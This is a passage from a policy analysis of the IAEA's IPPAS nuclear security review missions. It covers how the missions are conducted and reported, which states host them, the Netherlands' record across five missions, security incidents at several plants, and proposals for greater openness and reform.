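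How serious this gap is depends on how much the host reveals. The agency says that sharing appropriate sensitive information allows a more thorough evaluation, and a government that discloses its response times and lets the team watch a full exercise can expect better advice. The guidelines also ask the team to consider how effectively the host applies its own rules in practice. Experts can often judge this for a single procedure, such as checking badges at a gate, without being able to say whether the whole system would defeat an attack. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2026) may give future teams a better standard for judging a host's tests, since it covers how to check that a site's protection works as designed.

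### The report and who may see it

Near the end of the visit, the experts go through a working draft with their hosts to correct misunderstandings and discuss the wording. Photographs and diagrams need the host's consent. The team leader then presents the results at an exit meeting and hands over the draft report.

The host has four weeks to send the agency one consolidated set of comments. The technical officer completes the text in consultation with the team leader and sends it to the government through official channels, about two months after the mission according to the brochure. The agency decides the final wording, but the host has two opportunities to argue for gentler phrasing. Softer wording may do little harm while the host is the main reader, because its officials heard the original criticism in person. It would matter more if another government were relying on the report for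 assurance.

The experts sign an IAEA confidentiality undertaking and sometimes a second declaration for the host. They handle their notes according to the host's rules for sensitive information. Before the team leaves the country, the technical officer collects all the sensitive information and destroys or returns it.

The host receives one copy of the final report and the IAEA keeps one, for use in its later work with the same country. The agency classes the report as highly confidential and restricts it to staff who need to know its contents. It will not give the report, or any part of it, to anyone else without the host government's express permission.

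Good practices circulate a little more widely. Since 2016 the agency has collected them in a database, with the host's permission, and each member state names the officials who may use it. By the end of 2019 it held 532 entries from 90 missions. The public brochure prints 100 of these, edited to remove sensitive details about the hosts. Governments can therefore learn from one another's successes, but they can't use the database to find out whether several other countries have had trouble with the same type of alarm. That sort of knowledge spreads mainly through experts who have served on several missions, and they have promised to protect what they learned.

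The IAEA normally announces a mission to the public in a press release. Its *Nuclear Security Report 2025* states that it announced all the year's missions to member states this way, subject to its confidentiality arrangements with them.

### Follow-up

After the report arrives, the host or the IAEA can propose a consultation about what help the host needs. The IAEA can train staff, help draft laws, advise on the design basis threat or help upgrade a site, and other governments may help directly. According to the guidelines, states normally carry out most of the advice without outside help.

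A follow-up mission is a separate visit that needs a new request. The guidelines recommend one within three to five years, and the 2023 brochure mentions three to four. Japan's came three years after its first mission. At a minimum, the team reviews what the host did about the earlier recommendations and suggestions. The host may add another site or a new subject. The visit is usually shorter than the first, and the agency tries to send the same leader and some of the same experts, who already know the system and the earlier criticisms.

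The follow-up team asks whether the host has addressed each piece of advice, whether and how it evaluated the changes, and what difficulties remain. It also considers whether the threat, the law or the technology has changed since the first visit. The team asks whether physical protection has become more effective overall, but it may have no more access to the relevant figures than the first time, so it may again depend on the host's own evaluation. A government that has not acted on the advice can avoid these questions by not requesting another mission.

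### An invented finding, from observation to follow-up

The following case is invented, but its steps follow the guidelines. A country with one nuclear power plant requests modules 1, 2 and 5. The plant's written policy is to cancel a contractor's computer accounts on the day the contract ends, and the head of computing confirms this in an interview.

On the fourth day, the plant agrees to show a visiting expert the list of accounts on the server that controls doors and badges. The expert compares it with the list of current contractors. Four accounts belong to people who appear to have left months ago, and one of the accounts allows remote access. At the team's meeting that evening, a colleague who has been interviewing the personnel office explains that the office tells the computing department when employees leave, but nobody does the same for contractors.

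The expert writes a technical note, and the team agrees on a recommendation that the operator end contractors' access to physical protection systems when their contracts end and check the accounts regularly. The recommendation is based on the IAEA's recommendations that operators protect such systems against compromise and restrict sensitive information to people who need it. The team adds a suggestion that the plant link its contract records to the account system so that access ends automatically. The IAEA's recommendations don't include this method, but it has worked well at plants in the experts' own countries.

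The team asks whether the plant's last simulated attack included contractors' accounts, rather than trying to log in from outside itself. Plant staff say it didn't, so the team also recommends including them in the next one. The team can't tell whether anyone has misused the four accounts it found. In its comments on the draft, the host points out that one of the four contractors still has a valid maintenance agreement, so the final report refers to three accounts.

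Four years later the government requests a follow-up mission, and the same expert returns. The plant presents its new procedure, the regulator's inspection records and a summary of a simulated attack that used a contractor's account. The current list of accounts includes no one who has left. But the engineers of a foreign supplier share one login, which the plant plans to replace with individual accounts when it installs a new badge system. The team reports that the host has carried out both recommendations and makes a new one about the shared login. In its press release, the IAEA welcomes the country's progress on computer security but doesn't mention the accounts.

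## Which states invite missions, and why?

The IAEA sent its first IPPAS missions to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996. It had completed 63 missions in 40 countries by late 2014 and 100 missions in 60 countries by September 2023. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025) reports 108 missions in 63 countries by the end of 2024. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of nuclear policy, lists only Bangladesh and Kenya as hosts for 2025. Kenya had never hosted before, so the total at the end of 2025 was probably 110 missions in 64 countries.

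This works out at just over three missions a year up to 2014 and four and a half a year over the next decade, despite the pandemic. The pace is uneven, though. The IAEA completed six missions in 2024 and two in 2025, both near the end of the year, so the five it counted between July 2024 and June 2025 must all date from 2024. With numbers this small, a year with few missions may only mean that a few governments postponed.

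In *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (2025), Laura Holgate, a former American ambassador to the IAEA, dates the decline to 2024. She counted three missions that year, down from five or six a year before the pandemic. The IAEA's count of six for 2024 is more credible, because the agency has published photographs of teams at work that year in Japan, Romania, Rwanda, the United States and Zimbabwe.

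The agency's totals don't separate follow-up missions from other visits. They list 108 missions to 63 countries, so 45 missions went to a country that had already hosted one. Fewer than 45 were follow-ups, because some return visits were new reviews. For example, Bangladesh's second mission came 16 years after its first and covered a power plant that did not exist in 2009. New hosts still account for about half of recent missions (23 of the 45 between 2015 and 2024).

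### What the hosts have to protect

The countries that host missions range from those with nuclear weapons to those whose most dangerous radioactive material is used in hospitals to treat cancer. The table gives examples of sites that teams have visited since 2023.

| Host and year | What the country has | A site the team visited |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 2023 | Medical and industrial sources | A radiotherapy machine at a cancer centre |
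| Netherlands, 2023 | A power reactor and research reactors | The Netherlands Cancer Institute, Amsterdam |
| Zambia, 2023 | Medical and industrial sources | The Cancer Diseases Hospital, Lusaka |
| Japan, 2024 | Power reactors and separated plutonium | The Mihama power plant |
| Romania, 2024 | Power reactors | The Cernavoda power plant |
| Rwanda, 2024 | Medical and industrial sources | A thermal power station with measuring devices that contain radioactive sources |
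| United States, 2024 | Nuclear weapons and power reactors | A reactor physics facility at Sandia National Laboratories |
| Zimbabwe, 2024 | Medical and industrial sources | A radioactive waste facility |
| Bangladesh, 2025 | A research reactor and a power plant under construction | The Rooppur power plant |

Most hosts have no uranium or plutonium that could be made into a nuclear weapon. The Foreign Service Journal counts 22 countries that hold such material, so at least 41 of the 63 hosts have none. Only about 30 countries operate nuclear power plants, so roughly half of the hosts, or more, have no power reactor.

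Missions to these countries are still worthwhile. A thief can't build a nuclear bomb from a hospital's radiation source, but could use it to contaminate a street or a railway station. Theft and loss of such sources are also more common than theft and loss of nuclear material. Between 1993 and 2024, governments reported 4,390 incidents of trafficking, theft, loss and other unauthorised activity to an IAEA database. According to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, 59% involved radioactive material of this kind and 14% involved nuclear material. But the number of missions is a poor measure of how much of the world's weapons-usable material foreign experts have helped to protect.

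### The nuclear-armed states

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have hosted missions. The United Kingdom hosted one in 2011, which included a visit to the Sellafield nuclear site, and another in 2016. China hosted a mission to the Fangjiashan power plant in 2017, and France hosted one in 2018.

The first mission to the United States, in 2013, visited a research reactor in Maryland that belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The second, by a team of nine, lasted from 26 February to 8 March 2024 (IAEA 2024). It was the first hosted by the Department of Energy, whose laboratories and plants design and build American warheads. Although Sandia is one of the department's weapons laboratories, the team went there to visit a facility for critical experiments, where researchers assemble just enough nuclear fuel to sustain a chain reaction.

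Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not appear to have hosted a mission, though an unannounced visit is possible. Russia does supply experts to review other countries, including Bangladesh. The Hiroshima report finds that, among the states it surveys, Western countries have hosted more missions and follow-ups, while some other countries have never hosted any.

Even in the four nuclear-armed states that have hosted missions, the teams did not review the protection of weapons. The missions exclude military material and the sites that hold it, as does the amended Convention. A nuclear-armed state can therefore count as a host without letting the teams review how it protects its most dangerous material.

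### Why governments ask

Some governments plainly want the advice, because they request repeat missions. Japan hosted missions in 2015, 2018 and 2024, and its representative, Shimizu Chitaru, said they play a vital role in strengthening nuclear security (*Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, 2026). Nuclear Engineering International reported that Switzerland requested a follow-up to its 2018 mission and added the security of radioactive material, so that the review covered all five modules. A government that wanted only publicity would have little reason to have a second team check whether it had acted on the first team's advice.

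For poorer countries, a mission can also lead to practical help. The IAEA agrees a plan with each interested state that lists and prioritizes its nuclear security needs, using the findings of IPPAS missions. The agency reports that governments are strongly interested in such help with carrying out a team's recommendations. But a government can get help without hosting a mission. By the end of 2024, 93 states had approved plans and only 63 had hosted a mission, so at least 30 had a plan without having hosted one.

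A mission may also strengthen the national regulator, which usually acts as host. In Zimbabwe, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the Radiation Protection Authority hosted a team that met the Office of the President and Cabinet and the ministries of health, defence and transport. A small regulator may struggle to get these meetings on its own, and it can later cite the foreign experts' opinion if it wants more staff or stronger powers. This motive is hard to document because few regulators would admit to inviting foreigners to pressure their own government.

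The desire for a good reputation is much easier to document, at least in the American case. Sandia Lab News, the laboratory's own newspaper, presented the 2024 visit as a way to show the world how seriously the United States takes protecting nuclear material. In May 2024 the IAEA's director general handed the final report to the deputy energy secretary, David Turk, at a ceremony during an international conference in Vienna (Department of Energy, 2024). The Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, quoted the official view that hosting a mission "models good global nuclear security citizenship".

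The United States also put a lot of work into the visit. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia named NNSA “Security Team of the Year”* (2025) reported that 70 people, nearly eight for each visiting expert, received certificates for helping to plan and run it. They worked for Sandia and its government field office, and the award came from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Remarks at International Physical Protection Advisory Service*, Hruby (2024) opened the mission by linking it to a worldwide revival of nuclear power. The United States wants countries that are new to the technology to guard it well, and it can more easily urge them to accept a review if it has accepted one itself.

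There is less direct evidence that governments invite missions to reassure their neighbours. The best evidence is that some governments publish parts of the reports, which they would not need to do if they only wanted advice. Australia, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden have done this, and Switzerland released parts of its 2018 and 2023 reports in May 2024. The Hiroshima report calls publication common practice, but these seven countries are only about one in nine hosts. All seven are wealthy democracies, whose own citizens and parliaments may be the main audience.

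### The 2014 promise to accept reviews

The clearest political commitment to host missions came from the Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague in March 2014, where 35 of the 53 participating countries signed a joint statement on strengthening nuclear security. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign at the time (Security Magazine, *35 Countries Pledge to Boost Nuclear Material Security*, 2014). That October, the Netherlands asked the IAEA to circulate the statement to all its members, and the statement became known by its document number, INFCIRC/869.

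NTI's guide for governments, *Joint Statement on “Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation” (INFCIRC/869)*, explains the statement's four commitments. Signatories subscribe to the IAEA's security fundamentals, undertake to meet the intent of its recommendations, and ensure that the people responsible for security are demonstrably competent. They also agree to keep improving by assessing themselves, "hosting peer reviews (e.g., IPPAS) periodically", and acting on the results. The statement does not define "periodically", so a signatory that has not invited a team for ten years can still say that it plans to. The statement also lists 14 optional actions, including supplying experts for missions and paying into the IAEA's security fund.

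Any IAEA member may sign the commitment. Jordan became the 36th signatory in November 2015, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, which describes such commitments as a way to assure the public that nuclear material is secure. India signed in June 2016, and the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Netherlands Concerning the Strengthening of Nuclear Security Implementation* (2014) lists Switzerland as joining in February 2020, bringing the total to at least 38 states. Neither India nor Israel, one of the original 35 signatories, appears to have hosted a mission since signing.

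The four summits held between 2010 and 2016 seem to have encouraged governments to invite reviewers. The Foreign Service Journal credits that period with a growing number of requests. But in a June 2025 NTI paper, Holgate described most of the 11 joint pledges that came out of the summits and became IAEA circulars as "dormant", meaning that no new countries had joined them in five years. The exception was a pledge on insider threats. Existing signatories may still be keeping their promises, and Japan, Romania and the United States, all among the original 35, hosted missions in 2024. However, the pledge is no longer bringing in governments that were reluctant in 2014.

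### Who pays and who supplies the experts

Voluntary contributions to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund pay for most of the agency's work in this field. In 2024 the donors were 21 states (including China and Pakistan), the European Union and 16 non-governmental bodies. The agency spent more than the fund's €28 million budget for the year. IPPAS missions compete for this money with many other activities, including the 157 training courses, workshops and schools the agency ran that year.

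The fund depends on fairly few donors. The European Union alone has given nearly €67 million to the IAEA's security work since 2003, according to EEAS, and in March 2026 the EU called on other donors to give more. Holgate reported that the fund's resources and donor base were shrinking, and that US budgets for international nuclear security work were falling steeply. If donors cut back further, the IAEA may have to turn down or delay requests, and this would probably hurt poorer hosts most because they are least able to afford to pay for advice.

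The missions use surprisingly little labour. If each expert spends about three weeks on a mission, five missions a year with teams of eight would take about 120 weeks of work, less than three people working full time. But the missions need specialists in several subjects, so the agency can't simply hire three people. The specialists' own governments have to release them from jobs guarding or regulating nuclear sites at home.

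Countries without large nuclear industries also supply experts. Kouame Remi Adjoumani of Côte d'Ivoire led the mission to Zimbabwe, with colleagues from Canada, Egypt, Türkiye, the United States and Zambia, which had hosted its own mission the year before. The team that reviewed a power plant and a fuel plant in Romania came from Canada, the United States and six European countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *International experts assess Romania’s nuclear security*. Americans served on both teams and on the one that went to Bangladesh, so a lasting American withdrawal would deprive the programme of expertise as well as money.

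### States choose whether, where and when

Missions happen only by invitation, so the hosts are not a representative sample of the world's nuclear states. A government may invite a team because it is confident in its security and expects praise, or because it needs help and hopes to get it. A government has the least reason to invite one if it suspects its security is weak, can pay for its own improvements and fears embarrassment. The programme is therefore likely to miss some of the countries where an outside review would be most useful.

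Governments may also be more willing to discuss some subjects than others. Another IAEA advisory service, INSServ, helps states detect and deal with radioactive material that has escaped official control, for example by improving checks at borders. By the end of 2024 it had reached 72 states, nine more than IPPAS, although it started six years later. One reason may be that INSServ does not require a government to show foreigners how it guards its sites. But INSServ also suits countries that have no such sites, so the comparison is only suggestive.

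Countries that invite missions also choose which sites are reviewed. The two missions to the United States visited a civilian research reactor and an experimental facility, and little can be inferred from their findings about how well other sites are protected. A host can offer its best site, one it has just improved, or one it is worried about. Offering a worrying site would make better use of the visit but risk a harsher report. Outsiders usually can't tell which kind of site the host has chosen.

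The timing of an invitation also matters. Bangladesh invited its second team about a year before Rooppur began supplying electricity, when planning mistakes were still cheap to correct. The US Department of Energy first hosted a mission 28 years after the IAEA's programme began. A government can also delay an invitation until it has finished an upgrade.

All this makes the programme's effect difficult to measure. If host countries had better security than other countries, the missions might have caused the difference, or governments that already took security seriously might have been more willing to invite them.

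## Have the missions made nuclear sites more secure?

IPPAS missions have contributed to changes in laws, regulations and staffing in some host countries. It is much harder to show that they have made sites more difficult to rob or sabotage, because most of the reports are secret and attacks are rare. The Netherlands has published enough for outsiders to follow some of the advice from one mission to the next, and its record is the best public evidence of the missions' benefits and limits.

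### Changes that hosts connect with missions

Finland hosted missions in 2009, 2012 and 2022. Petteri Tiippana, the head of its nuclear regulator, said in the IAEA's 2023 brochure that Finland was using the latest findings to renew its Nuclear Energy Act. This links a mission directly to a law, but Tiippana didn't say which provisions came from the team's advice, and Finland might have made some of the same changes anyway.

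Japan's account is more specific. Hiroyuki Sugawara of the Japanese regulator says that after the missions of 2015 and 2018, the country decided to strengthen computer security and employ more inspectors who understood it. The regulator added cyberattacks to its national threat assessment. It also required operators to take robust protective measures and to include defences against cyberattacks in their security plans. These changes affect what operators must do, so they are closer to actual security than a law still in preparation. Outsiders still can't tell whether the operators' computers became harder to break into.

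In Kuwait, a team pointed out in 2023 that it was unclear which government body was responsible for nuclear security, and that several bodies had overlapping duties. Elham Al Fares, a Kuwaiti official, hoped amended regulations would fix this. All three accounts come from a brochure that encourages governments to request missions, so it was unlikely to include a host that had found the advice useless.

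Follow-up missions should be a better source because foreign experts check what the host has done, but the public usually gets only their general impression. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the follow-up team in Switzerland saw "significant progress" on the 2018 findings. The article did not list the findings, so readers could not tell whether the Swiss had dealt with most of them or only a few important ones.

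### Eighteen years of advice to the Netherlands

The Netherlands hosted missions in 2005, 2008 and 2009, a follow-up in 2012 and a new mission in 2023. The follow-up team had seven experts. At least three had been on an earlier Dutch mission, and the leader, Joe Sandoval, had been on all three earlier missions. The IAEA's *Follow-up Mission Report* (2012) reviews 12 earlier recommendations to the state one by one. The team judged that the government had met nine and was still carrying out two. It did not separately assess the remaining one, on a design basis threat, but it judged that the government had met the same recommendation from a later mission.

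Some of the changes were substantial. The 2005 team advised the government to check whether it had enough staff working on nuclear security policy and inspection, and by 2012 staff numbers in both areas had doubled. It also doubted that the Dutch method of evaluating security systems showed how well those systems worked. By 2012 the state had a larger inspection programme and was holding force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking team tries to defeat a site's defences.

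At Borssele, the country's only nuclear power plant, the follow-up team watched a security exercise. It reported that extensive joint exercises had been used to "test and confirm the effectiveness" of the plant's protection. This evidence is unusually strong because it concerns how the defences performed, not just whether the right documents existed. The plant was also completing a large security upgrade, which the team praised without saying how much of it resulted from the 2005 advice.

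Other advice took years to carry out. The 2005 team recommended a design basis threat, and the Dutch government brought one into force in March 2011. By then the Netherlands had other reasons to act, since it accepted the amended Convention a month later. The prospect of another visit may also have helped, as the government requested the follow-up in the same month that it issued the design basis threat. During that visit, officials reached an agreement allowing periodic rechecks of employees with security clearances.

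In computer security, one suggestion can be traced to a later change. The 2012 team found that Dutch regulations had no specific provisions on computer security and that the design basis threat contained little or no detail about cyberattacks. Borssele had written its own description of the threat. The team suggested that the state give every site this kind of information. In *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (2016), a letter to parliament, the infrastructure minister reported that the government had produced a design basis threat for cyberattacks in 2014 and that the sites had put it into effect. But the government had already planned to cover cyberattacks in more detail before the team made its suggestion, so the mission did not start this work, though it may have made it faster or better.

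The 2023 team found steady improvement and concluded that the Dutch system was in line with the amended Convention. It also raised seven topics for the government to consider, which the IAEA's *2023 IPPAS-mission in The Netherlands* summarizes. At least four resemble issues from earlier missions.

| Subject | Earlier advice or finding | Position in 2012 | Advice in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Check whether there are enough (2005) | Numbers doubled; recommendation met | Evaluate whether the regulator has enough resources |
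| Sensitive information | Review how it is classified (2005) | Routine release stopped; recommendation met | Consider more detailed rules on what counts as sensitive |
| Use of force against intruders | Give guards more legal authority (2005) | Police respond instead; recommendation met | Evaluate whether the response is reliable enough |
| Computer security | Few national requirements (2012) | Team suggested new rules and threat information | Strengthen regulations and guidance |

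The use of force is the most instructive of these subjects. Dutch law bars private guards from using force, and the 2005 team wanted legislation to give them more authority. The government did not change the law. Instead, sites made sure that their barriers would delay an attacker for longer than the police would take to arrive. The 2012 team accepted this and counted the recommendation as met. In 2016 the minister told parliament that nuclear sites did not need armed units stationed there, partly because there were good arrangements for bringing them in quickly.

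The 2023 team was less satisfied. It noted that an attacker might need relatively little time to sabotage a reactor, and that many countries had concluded they needed armed responders on site. It also found that the agreement for Dutch police to respond was out of date. The team did not claim that the police would arrive too late, but its advice shows that a follow-up team can mark a recommendation as met while the original concern remains open.

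A later mission can return to a subject even if the earlier advice worked, because threats change and experts have different views. The Netherlands also planned to build more nuclear power plants, which would increase the regulator's workload. The government could therefore reasonably need more staff, even after doubling their number in the previous decade.

### What the Dutch reports reveal and withhold

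The 2012 team made 14 new recommendations and 37 new suggestions, and identified six good practices. The published part of its report includes only the national-level findings: four of the recommendations, eight of the suggestions and two of the good practices. The government withheld the 45 pages of chapters on five sites. A reader can learn that the team wanted the government to review the regulator's independence, but not which alarms or barriers needed work.

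The published summary reveals one serious problem at a named site, the Petten research centre, which fell short of both the IAEA's recommendations and Dutch requirements. The team called for urgent action and particularly wanted the operator to remove highly enriched uranium, which can be used in nuclear weapons, from one of the site's reactors. An IPPAS team had already reviewed Petten in 2008, but more than three years of work had not brought the site up to standard.

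The responsible minister gave parliament a more favourable account in September 2012. In *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken, Landbouw en Innovatie* (2012), the minister wrote that the Netherlands met international standards. The letter reduced the new recommendations to two main points, adopting the latest IAEA recommendations and preparing for cyberterrorism. It did not mention Petten or the regulator's independence, which the team had listed among its key recommendations. By then the minister had approved a security plan for every site, so Petten may have improved since the visit. Even so, the letter alone gave a rosier picture than the experts had, so a foreign government seeking assurance would need the team's own words as well as the host's summary.

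The Dutch government released less after the 2023 mission. It could not publish the whole report for security reasons, according to *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2024), so parliament received only the summary. The IAEA also reviewed Dutch nuclear safety regulation and radioactive waste management that year, and parliament received both final reports. The security summary describes the seven topics but does not list the individual recommendations. The government aimed to finish the work from all three reviews and a separate evaluation of its nuclear law by the end of 2026. Without the list of security recommendations, outsiders will have trouble checking whether it has done so.

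Nilsson and colleagues reported in 2016 that Hungary, like Canada and the Netherlands, had published findings about its national regulatory system.

### Failures at Sellafield, Doel and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

A security failure in a country that has hosted a mission counts against the mission only if the weakness existed when the team visited and the team had a chance to see it.

In October 2024 a London court fined Sellafield Ltd, the state-owned company that runs the British nuclear site, £332,500 for cybersecurity offences. The company had pleaded guilty to failing to adequately protect sensitive information on its network and failing to arrange required annual checks of its computer systems. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which brought the case, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

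The offences took place between 2019 and 2023. An IPPAS team had visited Sellafield in 2011, on the mission that tried out computer security reviews before the module was ready, but the IAEA did not specify in its brochure which British sites those reviews covered. The team could not have foreseen that the company would skip a check ten years later. It may have warned about related weaknesses, but the case doesn't show whether it did. The case does show that a visit, even one with a computer security expert, doesn't guarantee good practice a decade later.

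Someone drained the lubricating oil from a steam turbine at the Doel power plant in Belgium in August 2014. This badly damaged the turbine and kept the reactor out of service until December. The sabotage took place in the non-nuclear part of the plant and released no radiation. Investigators suspected an insider, but nobody has been publicly identified. Belgium hosted its first IPPAS mission that November, after the sabotage, so the case can't show that a team overlooked a weakness at Doel.

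The timing is closer at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a large Japanese power plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company. In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's identity card to enter the central control room. In early 2021 it emerged that the plant had gone for long periods without adequate substitutes for faulty intrusion detectors. That April the Japanese regulator barred the company from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which prevented it from restarting the reactors. The ban lasted until December 2023.

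Japan's second mission took place in 2018, less than two years before the incident with the card. But Sugawara's account of the Japanese missions concentrates on computer security and leaves unclear whether either team examined badges and alarms at this plant. The 2018 team might have seen working detectors that broke down later. If it reviewed how the plant controlled access and missed a habit of careless checks, that would count against the mission, but the public evidence doesn't establish that this happened.

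The three cases don't prove that missions work, or that a team missed something it should have found. Part of the problem at Sellafield and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was with routine tasks, such as arranging a test or replacing a broken detector. Somebody has to check such tasks all year round, and a team that visits for two weeks every few years can't.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Ideally, a researcher would compare security at many sites before and after missions, and also at similar sites that had no mission. The first obstacle is secrecy. The results of drills and simulated attacks would be more informative than the number of new regulations, but governments have good reason to hide them. Even the share of recommendations that hosts carry out is unknown across the programme. The IAEA keeps copies of the reports and could perhaps calculate a figure from follow-up missions without naming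 countries, although hosts that ask for a follow-up have probably done more than those that don't.

There is also no natural comparison group, because governments choose whether to invite a team. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) counts more than two dozen states that requested or received missions during the summit years, 2010 to 2016. Nearly three dozen states passed new laws or updated their regulations in the same period. Some of these changes may have followed a team's advice, but governments were also trying to meet the requirements of the amended Convention and to have something to announce at the next summit.

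Successful attacks are so rare that we can learn little about the missions' effect by counting them. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers would succeed at a typical site once every 200 years on average, and that a mission halves this risk. Twenty sites that had missions would have about a 61% chance of all avoiding a successful attack for a decade. Without missions, the chance would be about 37%. A decade without a successful attack would therefore be weak evidence that the missions had worked.

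Seizures of stolen material are also hard to interpret. Bunn, Roth and Tobey (2019), in *Revitalizing Nuclear Security in an Era of Uncertainty*, found no seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium since 2011, but they warned that public information about the earlier cases gave little confidence that the leaks had been stopped. Better security could explain the lack of seizures, but so could more careful smugglers or less effective policing.

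Governments may also be mistaken about their own sites. In 2012 protesters broke into Y-12, an American complex that stores highly enriched uranium for weapons. Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* that American security officials would have ranked Y-12 among their most secure sites a week before the break-in. No IPPAS team had reviewed Y-12, which is part of the weapons complex. But the case shows a problem for any reviewer who relies on what the host says, because the officials could have answered every question honestly and still given a false picture of the site's security.

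### How outside experts judge the programme

Despite these difficulties, Bunn and colleagues wrote in 2019 that peer reviews were important for improving security and building confidence in it. They called IPPAS the IAEA's premier programme for reviewing the security of nuclear material and sites. They based their argument mainly on what reviews can do, not on measurements of how much security improved at the sites.

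They also counted 85 missions up to 2018, of which 50 went to countries that had possessed separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium at some point. Another 20 went to countries with power reactors but none of this material, and 15 to countries with neither. By that measure the programme was fairly well targeted, but ten of the 24 countries that the researchers listed as having such material had never hosted a mission. About 85% of the world's weapons-usable material was for military purposes, so most of it would have been unaffected even if every mission had been a complete success.

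The 2016 Harvard report focused more on what other countries can learn. Bunn and colleagues found that nobody, including the IAEA and the American government, had a complete picture of nuclear security around the world. The United States had tried to assemble one, partly from classified information, but substantial gaps remained. The researchers reasoned that because mission results are confidential, other countries can be only as confident in them as they are in the IAEA.

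In a 2016 paper for the Stanley Foundation, an American policy organisation, Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant also criticised how little outsiders learn. Nilsson had directed the IAEA's nuclear security office. The three thought IPPAS was widely accepted and helped build confidence between states, but needed reform and more capacity.

### Proposals for reform

The Stanley Foundation paper proposed raising the number of missions to about 20 a year. About 11 of these would be needed to review every country that then had some kind of nuclear programme, at least 56 in all, once every five years. Roughly ten more would go to countries that have only strong radioactive sources. The IAEA averaged 3.6 missions a year up to 2016 and has averaged about four since, a fifth of the proposed number.

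The proposal would keep so many reviews manageable by concentrating missions on a country's laws and its regulator. Teams would still visit some sites, but mainly as examples of how the national rules worked in practice. National authorities would do most of the evaluation of individual sites, and operators would compare their methods with one another. This would be cheaper, and the findings would be easier to publish. But reviewers would spend less time at the places where theft or sabotage would happen. A good regulator could make up for this, as Japan's eventually did at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, but the countries most in need of a review may not have one.

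The paper also called for an internationally accepted system for certifying experts, because there were no clear criteria for their qualifications. National training centres could run the courses. The paper suggested that countries look for a common way to give experts security clearances, which might make hosts more willing to accept the experts. It recommended studying how the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, reviews national aviation authorities. It also raised the possibility of giving operators with excellent security better insurance terms or tax credits.

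To reduce secrecy, they proposed a standard template for releasing the less sensitive findings after a mission. The IAEA could also circulate common findings without naming the country or site. Governments can already look up good practices in the IAEA's database, and this would tell them about common faults as well.

The Harvard researchers put more weight on testing. Their 2019 recommendations included realistic assessments of vulnerabilities and regular sharing of incidents and the lessons learned from them. These would address a weakness that the Stanley Foundation's proposals largely do not address, since a better-publicised review of regulations would still not show whether a site's defences work. They noted in their 2016 report that the United States had several times let foreign experts watch force-on-force exercises. Experts learn much more from watching an exercise than from being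 told that exercises take place, but few governments are likely to be so open with countries they distrust.

### Would openness make hosts less candid?

The main argument against publishing more is that people would tell the experts less. The Stanley Foundation paper acknowledged that most of those involved considered all information from a mission sensitive. Tiippana, the Finnish regulator, called the chance for national experts to talk to the team in confidence one of the "key benefits of IPPAS missions not available elsewhere". A government might also respond to a publication rule by no longer inviting teams, and would then lose even the private advice.

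Dutch experience gives some reason to doubt that limited publication does this much harm. The government released national findings from 2012, including the criticism of Petten, and still invited another team. The 2023 team reported "outstanding cooperation and openness", but this praise is weak evidence because the 2012 team used very similar words, which may be a customary courtesy. The Netherlands also published less the second time, although it cited security rather than candour as the reason.

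Supporters of reform accept that details useful to an attacker should stay secret. The disagreement is over findings that would embarrass a government without helping an attacker, such as a regulator that lacks independence or an outdated agreement with the police. If these were published, parliaments and neighbouring countries could press for specific fixes, but governments with such problems would have another reason not to ask for a mission.

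## How can a reviewer without enforcement power have any effect?

An IPPAS team can't make a host do anything, so its advice works only through others who can. These might be the national regulator, other companies in the same industry, an insurer or a foreign government. They can help only if they know something of what the team found and have a reason to act on it.

### Four routes from advice to action

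A domestic regulator can make a foreign team's recommendation legally binding by writing it into an operator's licence. Japan's regulator did something like this after the country's first two missions, when it required operators to plan for cyberattacks. This approach suits confidential reviews because the regulator usually sees the report anyway. It works badly if the regulator is the problem, for example because it is too close to the industry. The team then has to hope that someone more senior reads the report and takes the problem seriously.

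Other companies may press a careless member of their industry to improve its security if they expect to share the blame for an accident there. They can lend it experts, complain to its directors or shut it out of shared services. But they have to know which company is careless, so the reviewer must give them at least some of the results.

A review can have financial consequences through insurers and funders. An insurer can raise the premium or refuse cover after a bad review. A donor may instead pay for the repair, as when the IAEA uses mission findings to plan its help to poorer countries. A host therefore has a reason to reveal its faults to reviewers if it expects a grant, but to hide them if it expects a higher premium.

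Parliaments, customers and neighbouring governments can also demand improvements. They depend most on disclosure and get the least from IPPAS, whose reports are confidential.

Three other organisations use these routes in different combinations. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) review the safety of nuclear power plants, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits aviation security. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for AI developers from voluntary schemes in both industries.

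| Body | Access | Who learns the results | Consequences of a bad result | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPAS | By invitation; the host agrees the scope | The host | Whatever the host decides | Some changes to laws, rules and staffing |
| INPO | Visits about every two years, plus monthly data | The owner, other chief executives and the insurer | Peer pressure, higher premiums, suspension | Fewer shutdowns, with several possible causes |
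| WANO | A review every four years, plus quarterly data | The operator | A follow-up visit after two years | Better reporting of events, but repeated faults |
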